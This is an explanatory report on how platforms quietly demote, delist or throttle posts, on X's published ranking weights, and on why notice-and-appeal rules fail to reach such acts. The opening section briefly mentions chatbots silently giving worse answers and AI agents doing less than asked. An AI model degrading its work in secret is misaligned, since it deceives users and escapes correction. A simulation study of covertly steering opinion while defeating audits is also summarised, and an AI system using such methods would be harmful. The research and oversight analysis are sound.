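# Graded and Invisible Interventions by AI Systems, and Oversight Built for Discrete Decisions

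## What are graded and invisible interventions?

People can see when a social media platform deletes their post, but they notice nothing unusual if the platform instead shows it to half as many people. The post stays up, other users can still reply to it, and its view count still rises, though more slowly than it would have. Both are actions against the post, and automated software often takes them without anyone reviewing that particular post. Yet public debate has dealt overwhelmingly with deletions and suspensions, as the communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie pointed out in *Reduction / Borderline Content / Shadowbanning* (2022).

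The same contrast exists outside social media. A company that runs a chatbot can make it refuse a question or deliberately give a worse answer without telling the user (silent degradation). An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with limited human direction, can decline a task or do slightly less than the user asked.

### Two separate distinctions

A graded intervention comes in degrees. A platform can lower a post's ranking score by 5% or by 60%. It can also throttle a link, deliberately delaying its delivery by a tenth of a second or by ten seconds while keeping it available. A binary intervention either happens or does not, as when a platform removes a post, bans an account, or refuses a request.

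The same measurement can lead to a discrete or a graded intervention. Many platforms use a classifier, software that learns from examples people have rated and then estimates how likely a new post is to be a problem. Suppose the classifier gives a post a 70% chance of breaking a rule. A platform that deletes every post scoring above 80% would leave this one alone, but a platform that lowers each post's rank in proportion to its score would move it down, and would move a post scoring 40% down by less.

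Graded interventions on platforms typically work through the recommender system, the software that scores items for each viewer and selects which to show and in what order. The EU's Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union, 2022) defines recommender systems broadly enough to cover the order of search results as well as feeds. Demotion, or downranking, lowers an item's place in a feed, a recommendation list or search results. Delisting keeps the item out of one of these features altogether but leaves it online. Delisting is hard to classify as binary or graded because each feature either includes or excludes the item, yet the total effect is partial. For example, a post that no longer appears in search results can still be read by people who arrive from the author's profile.

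Every ranking puts something last, so a low position does not prove that anyone intervened. In *An end to shadow banning?* (2023), the legal scholar Paddy Leerssen suggests defining demotion as a platform's adjustment to an item's relevance score after the item has earned that score from users' engagement. By this definition, a platform intervenes when it cuts a popular post's score by 30%, but not when a post ranks low because few people click on it.

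Interventions also differ in whether the affected person knows about them. An intervention is invisible when nobody tells that person about it and they cannot readily observe it. An act that leaves obvious traces is not invisible, even if the operator tries to hide it. Combining the two distinctions gives four cases.

| | Visible | Invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | An announced ban: the user tries to log in and finds a notice of suspension | A hidden forum post: the author still sees it and nobody else does |
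| Graded | A labelled reach limit: the post stays up with a note that the platform has restricted it | An unannounced demotion: the post sinks in other people's feeds and the author hears nothing |

Labelled limits on a post's reach show that a graded intervention can be visible. Twitter, now X, adopted these labels in 2023 under a policy described in *Freedom of Speech, Not Reach*. The first ones read "Visibility limited: this tweet may violate Twitter's rules against hateful conduct", according to Engadget's *Twitter starts putting labels on tweets with restricted reach*. Both the author and viewers see the label, and the author can appeal. The restrictions vary widely. X's *Our range of enforcement options* lists a lower place among replies, exclusion from search and trends, and confinement to the author's own profile. Readers could tell from the first labels which rule a post might have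 broken, but not how many viewers it had lost. X's *California Terms of Service Report*, a filing with the state's attorney general, also omits the degree of restriction, sorting content only into what remains, what X restricts and what it removes.

The hidden forum post is the opposite case, a binary act that its target does not see. It is hard to conceal for long, however, because replies, likes and views all stop together, and Leerssen notes that the poster can check by logging out, switching accounts or asking a friend to look. A demotion is much easier to conceal. Visibility on a platform fluctuates and differs from viewer to viewer, so a drop in views could have many causes besides a cut in reach, and an operator that wanted to avoid detection could lower an item gradually. The two distinctions are therefore separate but related, since making an act graded helps to make it invisible.

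In practice, interventions are often both graded and invisible. Platforms typically reduce the visibility of content without notifying its author or viewers, according to *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026). Such reductions are also common. Gillespie quotes a statement Facebook made in July 2021, after President Biden accused the company of letting COVID-19 misinformation spread. Facebook said that since the start of the pandemic it had removed more than 18 million instances of such misinformation, and had labelled and reduced the visibility of more than 167 million other pieces of COVID-19 content, about nine times as many. In a related article, *Do Not Recommend* (2022), Gillespie argues that platforms benefit when these techniques get less attention than their removal policies.

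### The word "shadowban"

Shadow banning predates the term. Samantha Cole, who traced its history for Vice in 2018, found early versions on the bulletin board systems of the 1980s, the forerunners of web forums. Administrators could set a "twit bit" that limited a troublesome user's access. One person who claimed to have run such a board remembered a setting called "coventry", after the English idiom for ostracising someone. It hid a user's messages, but the administrator could release any worth reading. Rich Kyanka, who created the humour site Something Awful, told Cole that its moderators invented the term "shadow ban" in 2001. They used it as a joke on people trying to provoke others, and replaced it with ordinary bans within a year.

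By 2006 the technique had a practical purpose, which was to get unwanted users to leave. Michael Pryor, the president of Fog Creek Software, described how the company's FogBugz program made a post invisible to everyone except the person who wrote it. Hojati and Nault's *Content Moderation with Shadowbanning* quotes him as saying that such users "get silenced and eventually just go away". The method relied on deception, since a user who learned of it could open another account.

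The wider meaning reached the general public in 2018. Twitter had changed how it ranked search results for accounts it believed were acting in bad faith, and a bug kept some accounts out of the suggestions that appear as people type in the search box. Some conservatives called this a shadow ban, and Donald Trump accused Twitter of using the practice against prominent Republicans. Twitter answered that the bug had affected hundreds of thousands of accounts regardless of politics, and that "We do not shadow ban." The denial relied on the old definition, under which only the author can find the content, and it was correct in that sense because other users could still see and answer posts from the affected accounts. But as Leerssen observes, the denial left open whether Twitter was downranking people without notice. Gillespie prefers the word "reduction" because critics who say "shadowbanning"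 give platforms an easy way to deny the charge while doing something very similar.

Current usage takes in a range of measures. *Shadowbanning* (2024), an overview for researchers in information systems, distinguishes four:

- a ghost ban, which hides content from everyone but the account holder
- a search ban, which takes content out of the platform's internal search
- a search suggestion ban, which takes it out of the names or phrases that appear as a user types
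- downtiering, which makes content less prominent, for example by hiding replies until a reader asks for more

Only the ghost ban matches the original meaning of "shadowban". Search bans and suggestion bans are forms of delisting, and downtiering is mostly demotion. The Digital Services Act still uses "shadow banning" to mean blocking a user from an online community without the user's knowledge, and it lists demotion as another way of restricting visibility. The term is now usually used in a broader sense, for any restriction on the visibility of a user or post that the user is not told about, so a labelled reach limit is not a shadowban, however severe it is.

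### What a challenge needs

Oversight means that someone other than the operator can find out what a system did and have it corrected. Notice, explanation and appeal serve the person affected. An audit looks at the system as a whole, usually on behalf of a regulator, researchers or the public. A recommender audit, for instance, tests how a recommender system distributes attention, either from outside or with data from the platform.

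Contestability is the part of oversight that belongs to the individual. It is the practical ability to learn of an act, get reasons for it, challenge it and have it corrected. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines a decision as contestable when the person has been given enough information to demand that the operator revoke it. The paper distinguishes this from recourse, which helps a person get a better result next time. For example, telling a job applicant that one more internship would have led to an interview provides recourse, whereas telling them that the software misread their CV gives them grounds to contest the decision. The paper also distinguishes contestability from justification, which concerns whether anyone should be using the model at all. Developers and the institutions that use a model have to show that it is reliable,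 but the individual has to find the error in a particular decision, which is hard for someone who does not know that a decision was made.

A practical test in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) has the same starting point. The test is whether a person affected by an AI-backed decision can see how to challenge it, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an understandable explanation and remedy. An author who does not know about a demotion cannot begin to challenge it.

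Formal work on contestability tends to assume a binary act as well. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) uses the example of a bank that wants to lend only to people who will repay. The bank can't observe in advance who will, so a model estimates each applicant's probability of repayment from their recorded data. The bank lends if the estimate exceeds a threshold and refuses otherwise. The decision is "normatively contestable" if the bank refuses someone who would have repaid or lends to someone who won't. It is "epistemically contestable" if it differs from the decision the bank would have made at the same threshold using the true probability, given correct data.

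On either definition the decision is right or wrong, with nothing in between. A demotion fits this scheme badly because it can vary in size. If a platform cuts a post's reach by 30% when its own policy called for 10%, the author's complaint is about the size of the cut. Measuring the cut requires a baseline *B*, the reach the post would have had without the intervention. If the actual reach is *R*, the reduction is 1 − *R*/*B*. The author can see *R* but not *B*, so they can't tell whether a post with 500 views lost half its audience (*B* = 1,000) or none of it (*B* = 500).

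In the sociology of law, *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980–81) describes three stages in how people come to make complaints: a person perceives an injury ("naming"), holds someone responsible ("blaming") and demands something from them ("claiming"). Many injuries are never perceived. Kritzer, who studies how lawsuits develop, calls the obstacle at this first stage the "recognition barrier". For an act by an automated system, it helps to divide the process into five steps.

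1. The person has to know that something happened. A deleted post is missing from the page, whereas a demoted post is where the author left it.
2. The person has to know who did it. A fall in views can come from a sanction, from a change to the ranking that affects everyone, from stronger competition or from followers who have lost interest.
3. The person has to learn which rule the operator applied, in order to argue that the rule is wrong or does not fit the case.
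4. The person has to show harm. For a graded act this usually means estimating the baseline, and Gillespie doubts that a post has any "normal" reach, since its spread depends on who saw it early, what it was competing with and what was in the news.
5. The person has to get a remedy. A platform can put a deleted post back. Lifting a demotion does not return the readers whom the post missed, or the further readers whom they would have brought.

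Leerssen distinguishes unexplained sanctions from secret ones. Someone who faces an unexplained sanction knows about it but has trouble arguing against the rule, while someone who faces a secret sanction doesn't know there is anything to challenge. Users are left to guess whether they have been sanctioned. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) describes the belief that one has been shadowbanned as a folk theory, which platforms deny and users cannot easily disprove. Some of those users will be right and others will have written an unpopular post, but they cannot tell which from what they see.

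To address secrecy, EU law requires platforms to send users a notice, called a statement of reasons, when they restrict the users' content. This notice helps with the first three steps and can point the author towards an appeal. It does not supply a baseline, so an author who knows about a demotion may still be unable to tell how much it reduced the content's reach.

Research that compares removing content with softer measures does not always separate the effect of severity from the effect of secrecy. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* describes an earlier study by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues of comments that Facebook had either removed or filtered from view. Removal made authors less likely to post similar comments later, while filtering had no significant effect. But removal came with a notice to the author, so the difference could be due to the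 harsher measure, the notice or both.

The same uncertainty affects the choice of a solution. A duty to notify would solve much of the problem if the main cause is secrecy. If the main cause is degree, overseers would also have to measure the effect of each act or look at something other than single acts. So where in the five steps do graded or invisible interventions escape oversight, and which of the two properties causes more of the trouble?

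## How can a system reduce reach without removing anything?

A social media feed usually has far more posts available than its viewer will read, so a platform can keep a post from most of its potential audience by ranking it lower.

### How a feed ranks posts

X has published much of the code behind "For You", the default feed in its app, so outsiders can see in some detail how it works. The software assembles each viewer's feed in six steps.

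1. It gathers candidate posts. Some come from accounts the viewer follows and others from strangers. To find the strangers' posts, the software turns the viewer's history and each post into lists of numbers and picks the posts that match best.
2. It predicts how this viewer would react to each candidate, estimating the probability of a like, a reply, a block, a report and so on.
3. It combines the predictions into a score.
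4. It adjusts the score, for example by multiplying it by a penalty.
5. It sorts the candidates by score.
6. It shows the top of the list.

The documentation that X (2026) released with the code in May gives the formula for the third step:

score = Σ *wᵢ* × P(*actionᵢ*)

P(*actionᵢ*) is the predicted probability that the viewer will take a particular action, and *wᵢ* is the weight X gives that action. Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones, so a post scores lower if the model predicts that the viewer may well report it. Before scoring, binary filters remove duplicates, old posts and posts from accounts the viewer has blocked, and another set removes spam and gore afterwards.

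JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 version of the software, found that it gathers a few thousand candidate posts, selects 50 and shows 35. The other 15 are spares that fill any gaps the last filter leaves. Nearly all candidates therefore go unseen on any given visit.

### Turning an estimate into a penalty

Suppose a classifier estimates that a post has probability *p* of being spam or misinformation. The platform can turn *p* into a multiplier *m* on the post's score in two ways.

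The system can set a threshold so that, for example, posts with *p* below 0.6 keep their full score (*m* = 1) and all others lose half (*m* = 0.5). Or it can make the penalty proportional to *p*, using a formula such as *m* = 1 − *p*/2. A post with *p* = 0.2 then keeps 90% of its score, and a post with *p* = 0.8 keeps 60%.

The choice between a threshold and a proportional penalty affects oversight. A threshold still produces a yes-or-no decision, even though the consequence is mild, and the platform could record that decision and notify the author. A proportional penalty reduces the reach of almost every post at least slightly, including harmless ones, and the system never makes a separate decision to act.

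The size of the multiplier is a poor predictor of how many readers a post loses. Suppose one viewer has 100 candidate posts, scored 0.99, 0.98 and so on down to 0.00, and reads the first 30. A post scored 0.80 ranks 20th, so this viewer sees it. A multiplier of 0.5 cuts its score to 0.40 and moves it to about 60th, so the viewer doesn't see it. If a second viewer has only 25 candidates and reads them all, the same multiplier changes only the order of the posts.

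| Multiplier | New score | Rank for the first viewer | Does the first viewer see it? | Does the second viewer see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | 0.80 | 20th | Yes | Yes |
| 0.87 | 0.696 | 30th | Yes | Yes |
| 0.86 | 0.688 | 31st | No | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | about 60th | No | Yes |

For the first viewer, a 13% cut in the score has no effect on whether the post gets read, a 14% cut hides it, and a larger cut has no further effect. The penalty is graded, but its effect on any one viewer is all or nothing, so only the total effect across the audience is graded. If 600 of a post's 1,000 potential viewers are like the first and 400 are like the second, halving the score reduces reach by 60%. With a different mix of viewers, the same cut could eliminate almost all of the post's reach or none of it.

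### Techniques outside the ranking formula

A platform can also leave a post out when it first selects candidates, so the ranking software never scores it. Gillespie distinguishes this from ranking a post lower, because a post left out will not appear however far the viewer scrolls, while a demoted post can still rank high for someone whose interests it fits very well. Platforms can apply either measure only to certain viewers, based on their age, region or viewing history.

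Delisting also reduces reach, by keeping content out of search results. Tumblr once let users post pornographic images and tag them "#porn", but returned no results to anyone who searched for that tag. Reddit "quarantines" some of its communities, keeping their posts out of search results and off the front page of anyone who has not subscribed. The quarantine is fairly visible, because people who go directly to the community see a warning page first. A search suggestion ban mainly affects people looking for an account whose name they only half remember.

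Replies have their own ranking. The blogger onyxdigital's *excluded to reduce gameability* describes a classifier in X's published code that examines reply threads for coordinated spam. A reply that scores zero sorts below every reply with a positive score, and few people will scroll that far under a popular post.

A platform can also slow down links to other sites. X sends clicks on links in posts through its own shortening service, t.co, which forwards the reader to the destination. In August 2023 the Washington Post reported that t.co was delaying clicks to certain sites by about five seconds. The sites included the New York Times, Reuters, Facebook, Instagram, Bluesky and Substack, and X began removing the delays after the story appeared. A reader who notices such a delay will probably blame the destination, whose operator sees only that fewer visitors arrive. But throttling is easier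 to measure than a demotion because anyone can time a link to one site against a link to another.

### How reduction became routine

Platforms developed most of these techniques for purposes other than policing speech. They already adjusted recommendations to keep out clickbait and repetitive videos, and Gillespie traces how they extended the practice to misinformation and to "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking a rule without doing so. By Gillespie's account, Facebook referred to showing fewer hoaxes as early as 2015. In May 2018, after two years of criticism for amplifying misinformation, it announced that it would use ranking to limit misleading or harmful posts that its rules allowed.

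YouTube followed in January 2019 with a policy covering, for example, videos that promote phony miracle cures or claim the earth is flat. The company presented the policy as part of its continuing work to improve recommendations, and nothing in the announcement's title indicated that it concerned harmful content. Twitter, LinkedIn and TikTok adopted similar measures with less publicity.

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, argued in November 2018 that banning borderline material would only move the problem. Wherever a platform draws the line, he said, people engage more with content the closer it gets to that line, even when they later say they dislike it. Facebook would therefore penalise such content until engagement fell near the line instead of rising. Gillespie doubts this theory of what people want, and points out that Zuckerberg's charts look mathematical but are not.

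Platform employees also gave Gillespie some less public reasons for demoting posts. Demotion brings fewer accusations of censorship than deletion, and it lets a platform act against new or evasive material that staff believe is harmful but cannot yet define. A user whose post is demoted on those grounds can hardly dispute how the rule was applied, because no one has written it down.

Facebook seems to have reused its removal classifiers to demote posts as well, deleting those with high scores and demoting those just below. YouTube trained a separate classifier on the judgements of paid raters, who researched each video's claims and used the manual Google gives its search raters. By late 2019 YouTube said that Americans were spending 70% less time, on average, watching borderline content that it had recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. Outsiders could hardly check the figure,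 because YouTube itself decided what counted as borderline.

### Penalties in X's code

X released code in January 2026, but researchers said it did not offer the kind of transparency that would help anyone understand the platform, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). In August X added the weights and much of the filtering code, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X has revised the code repeatedly since then. The newest version dates from early December. Mick, who read it with the help of an AI model, lists its weights in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*.

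| Action the model predicts | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.708 |
| Reply, when author and viewer follow each other | 20 |
| Block | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −55.72 |
| Mute | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

These weights multiply the predicted probability of each action, not the number of people who have already taken it. JOPR explains that reports are so rare that their predicted probability is tiny, so they need a large weight to have any influence. This is why it was wrong to say that one report cancelled 468 likes, a claim that spread in August. The claim divided the size of the report weight (234) by the like weight at the time (0.5). With the December weights, a 10% chance of a like adds about 0.07 to the score, and a 0.13% chance of "not interested" subtracts about the same amount.

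X raised the "not interested" penalty in four steps between August and December, from 43.2 to 55.72. The weight of a like rose proportionally more, so the penalty went from equaling about 86 likes to about 79. Every such change raises some posts and lowers others across the whole platform without anyone deciding on a particular post.

The system makes further cuts after calculating the weighted sum. In the August version, posts from accounts the viewer did not follow kept 75% of their score. A second post by the same author kept 62.5%, a third 43.75%, and later ones at least 25%. The two penalties multiply, so a third post from an account the viewer did not follow kept about a third of its score (0.4375 × 0.75), even if it broke no rule. These cuts fit Leerssen's definition of demotion because they adjust a relevance score that has already been calculated, but they apply to everyone and few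 people would call them sanctions. The negative weights can lower a post's rank just as far, but they fall outside the definition because they are part of the relevance score itself.

Penalties on individual posts work mainly through labels. X labels some posts as possible spam using a classifier tuned to miss as little spam as possible, so it also labels more legitimate posts. The label keeps a post out of recommendations to people who don't follow the author, but followers can still see it. By JOPR's count, X skips 26 such checks in a viewer's feed if the viewer follows the author.

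In November, X added labels for posts that bait people into replying, sharing or clicking. X says a post labelled for reply-baiting gets no credit for predicted replies, so how much its score drops depends on the viewer. Suppose the viewer and the author follow each other, and the model predicts a 20% chance of a like and a 10% chance of a reply. The score from these two predictions falls 93%, from 2.14 to 0.14. If the chance of a reply is only 1%, it falls 59%. Mick thinks the penalty is probably in force but could not confirm it, because the final switch is missing from the public code. The code also contains a 70% cut for strangers' posts that attract unusually many reposts or link clicks relative to likes, but X has not turned it on.

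X adapted the ranker from the published code of Grok-1, a language model by its sister company xAI. It takes in the viewer's past likes, replies and shares together with the candidate posts, and outputs the probabilities that go into the formula. X says it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature", so its engineers no longer specify which properties of a post should predict interest, though they still set the weights and multipliers. Anyone can look up how much a predicted "not interested" lowers a post's score, but the code doesn't show why the model predicted it for a particular viewer. X also uses Grok to check posts for spam and attach the reply-bait labels.

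### What the author can see

None of this changes anything on the author's screen. The calculations run on the platform's servers when a viewer opens the feed, and they give each viewer a different result. Asking a friend to look for the post exposes a ghost ban, but it can mislead here, because a friend who follows the author may find the post near the top while strangers never receive it. Researchers have tried to infer demotions from view counts, but these do not show conclusively whether a post was demoted.

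X has made part of the process visible. Its "Under the Hood" page, launched with the August release, lets people who have posted at least ten times in a month download a list of the labels on their account and posts. X said it wanted people to be able to find out for themselves whether a platform was limiting their reach (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). Roboin Blog (2026) reproduced one user's file, which covers 383 posts from July and includes the spam label, with a note that this label hides a post from recommendations. In September, X began telling users when local laws had reduced a post's visibility (Washenko, 2026, *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility*).

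The page is a real improvement on telling users nothing, but it covers only labels, and much of the ranking happens without them. A negative prediction or a repeat-author cut adds no label, and neither do some targeted demotions. In *Demoted, but not labelled*, onyxdigital points to code that exempts certain accounts' replies from a label but still saves a ranking score of zero for them. Someone who wrote such a reply could download the file and find no trace of the demotion.

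An author also could not calculate the lost reach from the published code, because that would require every potential viewer's history and the scores of all the other posts competing for a place in each feed at the time.

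## Why might rules written for bans miss a demotion?

Rules about bans usually follow the pattern of a court case. The platform applies a rule to one post or account, tells the user, gives a reason and offers an appeal that either upholds or reverses the decision. *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek, 2022) argues that most regulators and academics picture all content moderation as a rough online version of judges ruling on speech. That picture fits open sanctions fairly well. *Shadow banning*, Martínez Elebi and Cortés Roshdestvensky's study of Latin American users, notes that platforms generally tell people about removals and suspensions and let them appeal.

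The argument that such rules fail against demotions combines five claims, which can be true or false independently of one another:

1. Nothing happens that could trigger a notice.
2. Nobody can say how much reach the post should have had.
3. No clear line separates a penalty from ordinary ranking.
4. Each loss is too small to be worth an appeal.
5. The harm appears only in the total across many cases.

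### Does anything happen that could trigger a notice?

A rule can require notice when an account is banned, because a ban takes effect at a definite time. A demotion has no equally obvious moment for notice. The feed software may apply the same penalty to one post for 5,000 viewers in a day, and nobody would want a separate notice for each viewer.

But many demotions start when a classifier's score crosses a threshold and the software stores a label that triggers the penalty. That stored label is as definite as a suspension. Software that can look up the label to lower a score can also look it up to notify the author, as X's downloadable list of labels shows, so a platform that stores the label without notifying the author has chosen not to.

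YouTube's treatment of advertising revenue shows how much that choice matters. YouTube can "demonetise" a video, making it ineligible for a share of the revenue. This is a binary act, but as Leerssen recounts, creators usually could not detect it, because their earnings fluctuated and their payment statements did not list revenue by video. In 2018 YouTube began showing them the status of each video, which made it possible for them to organise against the policy. Many complained of inconsistency and discrimination. Some campaigned in public, and others moved to rival platforms or asked their audiences for donations.

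Proportional penalties and changes to the ranking formula involve no such act. A platform could tell authors about a proportional penalty only by attaching a notice to almost every post. Leerssen cites Facebook as an example of a formula change. In 2016 it added reactions such as "Haha" and "Angry", and at first counted them as stronger signals of engagement than a like, to encourage people to use them. It later found that "Angry" correlated with low-quality content and disinformation, and cut its weight to zero. Posts that made people angry lost reach, although nobody had flagged them. Facebook could have announced the change to everyone, but it had no individual decisions to report to authors.

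### What reach should the post have had?

A demoted user who objects to the size of the cut needs a baseline to measure it against, but a ranking has no neutral position that could serve as one. Leerssen quotes the legal scholar Rachel Griffin, who asks "what level of algorithmic visibility does anyone have a right to?" A ban doesn't raise this problem because it cuts off all of the account's reach, so the user need not prove how popular the account would have been.

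Lawmakers who want to regulate "amplification", or excessive reach, face the same difficulty in reverse. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* defines algorithmic amplification as extra reach relative to "some other neutral baseline". In *Making Amplification Measurable*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) consider the term too ambiguous for use in law and identify three common meanings, only one of which is comparison with a baseline algorithm. Even people who agree on that meaning can disagree about the baseline. Suppose a post gets 800 views, but would have had 500 in a newest-first feed and 1,000 in the platform's usual feed without a penalty. The platform has amplified the post by 60% relative to the newest-first feed and demoted it by 20% relative to its usual feed.

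Leerssen proposes using the engagement-based score as the baseline for identifying demotions. Facebook, for instance, has described first scoring posts for expected engagement and then running "integrity processes" that check for things like spam and borderline content. Under this proposal, a reduction at the later step is a demotion, so the platform should be able to tell an author whether one occurred.

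Nobody can reliably measure how many readers a post lost to a demotion, because nobody can observe how many it would have had otherwise. One could compare an account's demoted posts with its other posts. If the demoted ones average 600 views and the others 1,000, the estimated loss is 40%, but the demoted posts may also have dealt with a less popular subject. Leerssen considers such estimates rough, so he advises against exempting small reductions, such as 1%, from procedural safeguards.

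The missing baseline therefore makes it hard to judge whether a demotion was proportionate or to calculate damages. The platform can still report that it demoted the post and what multiplier it used.

### Where does a penalty end and ordinary ranking begin?

Leerssen distinguishes content moderation, in which a platform classifies content and enforces its rules through sanctions, from content curation, in which it selects relevant material from far more than anyone could read. Procedural rights such as notice and appeal apply to moderation. A demotion is hard to classify because it enforces a rule through the system used for curation.

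The freedom-of-expression rapporteur of the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, quoted by Martínez Elebi and Cortés Roshdestvensky, separates curation from moderation differently, defining curation as "automated decisions about the reach, ranking, promotion, or visibility of content". Taken literally, this covers every automated demotion, including one that punishes a breach of the rules. A law that gave users rights only against "moderation" could therefore cover or exclude the same demotion, depending on whose definition it adopted.

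Under Leerssen's test, a penalty applied after relevance scoring counts as moderation, and a change to the scoring counts as curation. Treating them differently makes sense because a penalty can target a chosen topic, post or account, and employees can apply it by hand, so it is better suited to censorship. A change to the scoring reaches its targets only indirectly, through audience behavior.

Leerssen's test still leaves a lot of power outside the safeguards. A platform that wanted less angry political content could train a classifier to find it and halve its score, or could set the weight of the "Angry" reaction to zero. The test would require notice for the first method but not the second, though the second would also lower the score of a charity's post about animal cruelty. That difference gives platforms a reason to move controversial measures into the ranking formula. Leerssen compares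 this to rules on public meetings, which push lawmakers into private talks, and wants regulators to examine the whole ranking process instead of relying on platforms' descriptions.

Even when a platform fully discloses a formula change, users have no case to appeal. In an interview on Hendrix's *The Sunday Show* (2022), Douek described the "break-glass measures" that Facebook announced before certain elections and before the trial over George Floyd's killing. Facebook temporarily slowed the spread of posts and enforced its rules more aggressively. Platforms concede that such measures catch more harmless speech, but defend them as worthwhile when the risk of unrest is high. An author whose post spread more slowly in those weeks could have read the announcement, but had no individual ruling to challenge.

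### Would anyone appeal?

Few people would fill in a form to recover 50 of a post's 500 views. Douek pointed out in the same interview that for every person who asked Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company created to review its moderation decisions, to have someone else's content taken down, 20 appealed because Facebook had removed their own. Facebook is unlikely to be 20 times worse at deciding what to remove than at deciding what to leave up, so the gap suggests that people appeal more when their own posts are affected. Mild demotions would therefore probably produce few appeals, even if platforms announced all of them and many were mistaken.

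However, a modest cut in a post's score can hide it from most of its potential viewers, and small losses can add up. Someone who publishes 200 posts a year and loses 50 views on each has lost 10,000 views, which may matter to a journalist or a shop owner. That person would be poorly served by an appeal form for each post, but might find it worthwhile to make a single complaint about the year's reach. Removals can also be trivial, and few people would appeal the loss of a throwaway comment. The claim therefore holds for small losses, which are common among graded acts but also occur with removals.

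### Harm that appears only in the total

Suppose a platform wants to reduce the influence of 1,000,000 accounts that each get 1,000 views a week. It could ban 100,000 of them, or cut the reach of all of them by 10%. Assume that 5% of the users who know about an action against their account appeal it.

| | Ban 100,000 accounts | Cut all 1,000,000 accounts by 10% without notice |
|---|---|---|
| Views lost per week | 100 million | 100 million |
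| Loss for each affected account | 1,000 views | 100 views |
| Users who know what happened | 100,000 | Possibly none |
| Appeals | 5,000 | Possibly none |

The ban is worse for each user it affects, because it removes their whole audience, while a demotion leaves most of it. But the two policies take the same number of views from the group, and a regulator who judged the platform by its appeals would investigate only the ban.

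The group's loss is hard to see in any one account's views. If an account's weekly views typically vary by about 200 (one standard deviation), a fall of 100 looks like an ordinary week. If the million accounts fluctuate independently, averaging them reduces the standard deviation to 200/√1,000,000, or 0.2 views, and a fall of 100 is 500 times as large. Someone with all the data could not overlook it, but they would still have to compare the group with other accounts to rule out a general cause, such as a holiday.

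Chen and Zaman (2024), in *Shaping opinions in social networks with shadow banning*, used a simulation to explore how a platform might steer opinion with hidden restrictions. They took follower links, posting rates and estimated opinions from Twitter data on the 2016 US presidential election and on France's Gilets Jaunes ("yellow vests") protests, and sampled 30,000 users from each dataset. Opinions ran from 0 to 1, with 1 the most favourable to Trump or to the protesters. In the model, a post moves a follower's opinion 0.3% of the way towards the author's if the two opinions are within 0.1 of each other, and otherwise has no effect.

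On each simulated day, an optimisation program chose which follower links to restrict and what share of posts to hide on each. The average restriction across the network could not exceed 5%. To raise the average opinion, the program restricted links where the author would lower the follower's opinion. After 365 days, the average was 9% higher than without intervention in the election network and 12% higher in the French one. When the aim was to polarise users instead, the variance of opinion was 40% higher in the election network and 60% higher in the French one.

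The bias was hard to detect by counting restricted users. At the start of the run that pushed opinion towards Trump, the program restricted a slightly larger share of Republicans than Democrats. In the French network, it moved opinion in favour of the protesters while restricting their supporters at almost three times the rate of their opponents. This happened because the program hid lukewarm supporters' posts from more committed followers, whose views those posts could have weakened. An auditor comparing restriction rates by political camp would have found no bias or the opposite bias. To find the real one, the auditor would have needed to know whose posts each follower had stopped seeing and which way those posts would have moved the follower's opinion.

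The simulation is better evidence for aggregate harm than for harm from tiny cuts. When Chen and Zaman allowed the program to hide less than half of the posts on any one link, opinions barely changed. The 5% average included severe restrictions on a few important links. The results also depend on how the simulation assumes people are persuaded, although the program made some progress towards its goals under every setting Chen and Zaman tried.

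Douek argues that case-by-case review misses what matters even when platforms remove content openly, and that adding ever more individual rights produces "accountability theatre". According to Pluralistic's *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (2022), which summarises a draft of the article, Facebook removed 933 million pieces of content in 2021. An error rate of 1% would have meant more than nine million mistakes. At that scale, the important decisions come before any particular case, such as whether to set a classifier to remove too much or too little. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Facebook's ban on mask advertisements also caught volunteers who were making masks. An appeal could restore one volunteer's post, but as Ari Waldman observes in a review for Jotwell, it would not change how the system was trained or designed. Some removals also depend on how a group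 of accounts behaves, so a reviewer looking at a single post cannot tell whether the decision was right.

Klonick (2023) replies in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* that scholars never held the simple courtroom picture Douek attacks, and that individual decisions are part of the system. Klonick argues that notice and appeal complement systemic oversight, and that treating the two as alternatives could undo protections that advocates worked hard to win. Douek accepts that individual errors can be early signs of a wider failure. This matters more for demotions than for removals, because a secret demotion doesn't produce even the isolated complaints that might prompt an investigation. Notice could therefore help people studying the whole system even if few recipients appealed.

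### Degree or secrecy?

Rules written for bans might miss a demotion because it is secret or because it is graded, and two acts from the opening section help to separate these causes. Hiding a forum post is secret, but the post is either hidden or visible. A labelled reach limit is graded and announced, so any difficulty that remains with it cannot be due to secrecy.

| Claim | Hidden forum post | Labelled reach limit | Main cause |
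|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing triggers a notice | The operator could notify but does not | The label is the notice | Secrecy |
| No agreed baseline | Not needed, since nobody else sees the post | Still missing | Gradedness |
| No clear line between penalty and ranking | Hiding a post from everyone is clearly a penalty | Clear for this post, but not for ranking in general | Gradedness |
| Loss too small to appeal | The loss is total | Still a problem if the limit is mild | Gradedness |
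| Harm only in the total | Possible | Possible | Scale, with both properties making it harder to notice |

The claim about notice is the easiest to address with a rule, and the EU's duty to state reasons is aimed at it. The claim depends on secrecy only where the system makes a separate decision about a post, such as when it stores a label. A platform that ranks posts by formula alone could publish every change to the formula the same day and still have no decision about a particular author's post to put in a notice.

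## Does European law treat a demotion as a decision that must be explained?

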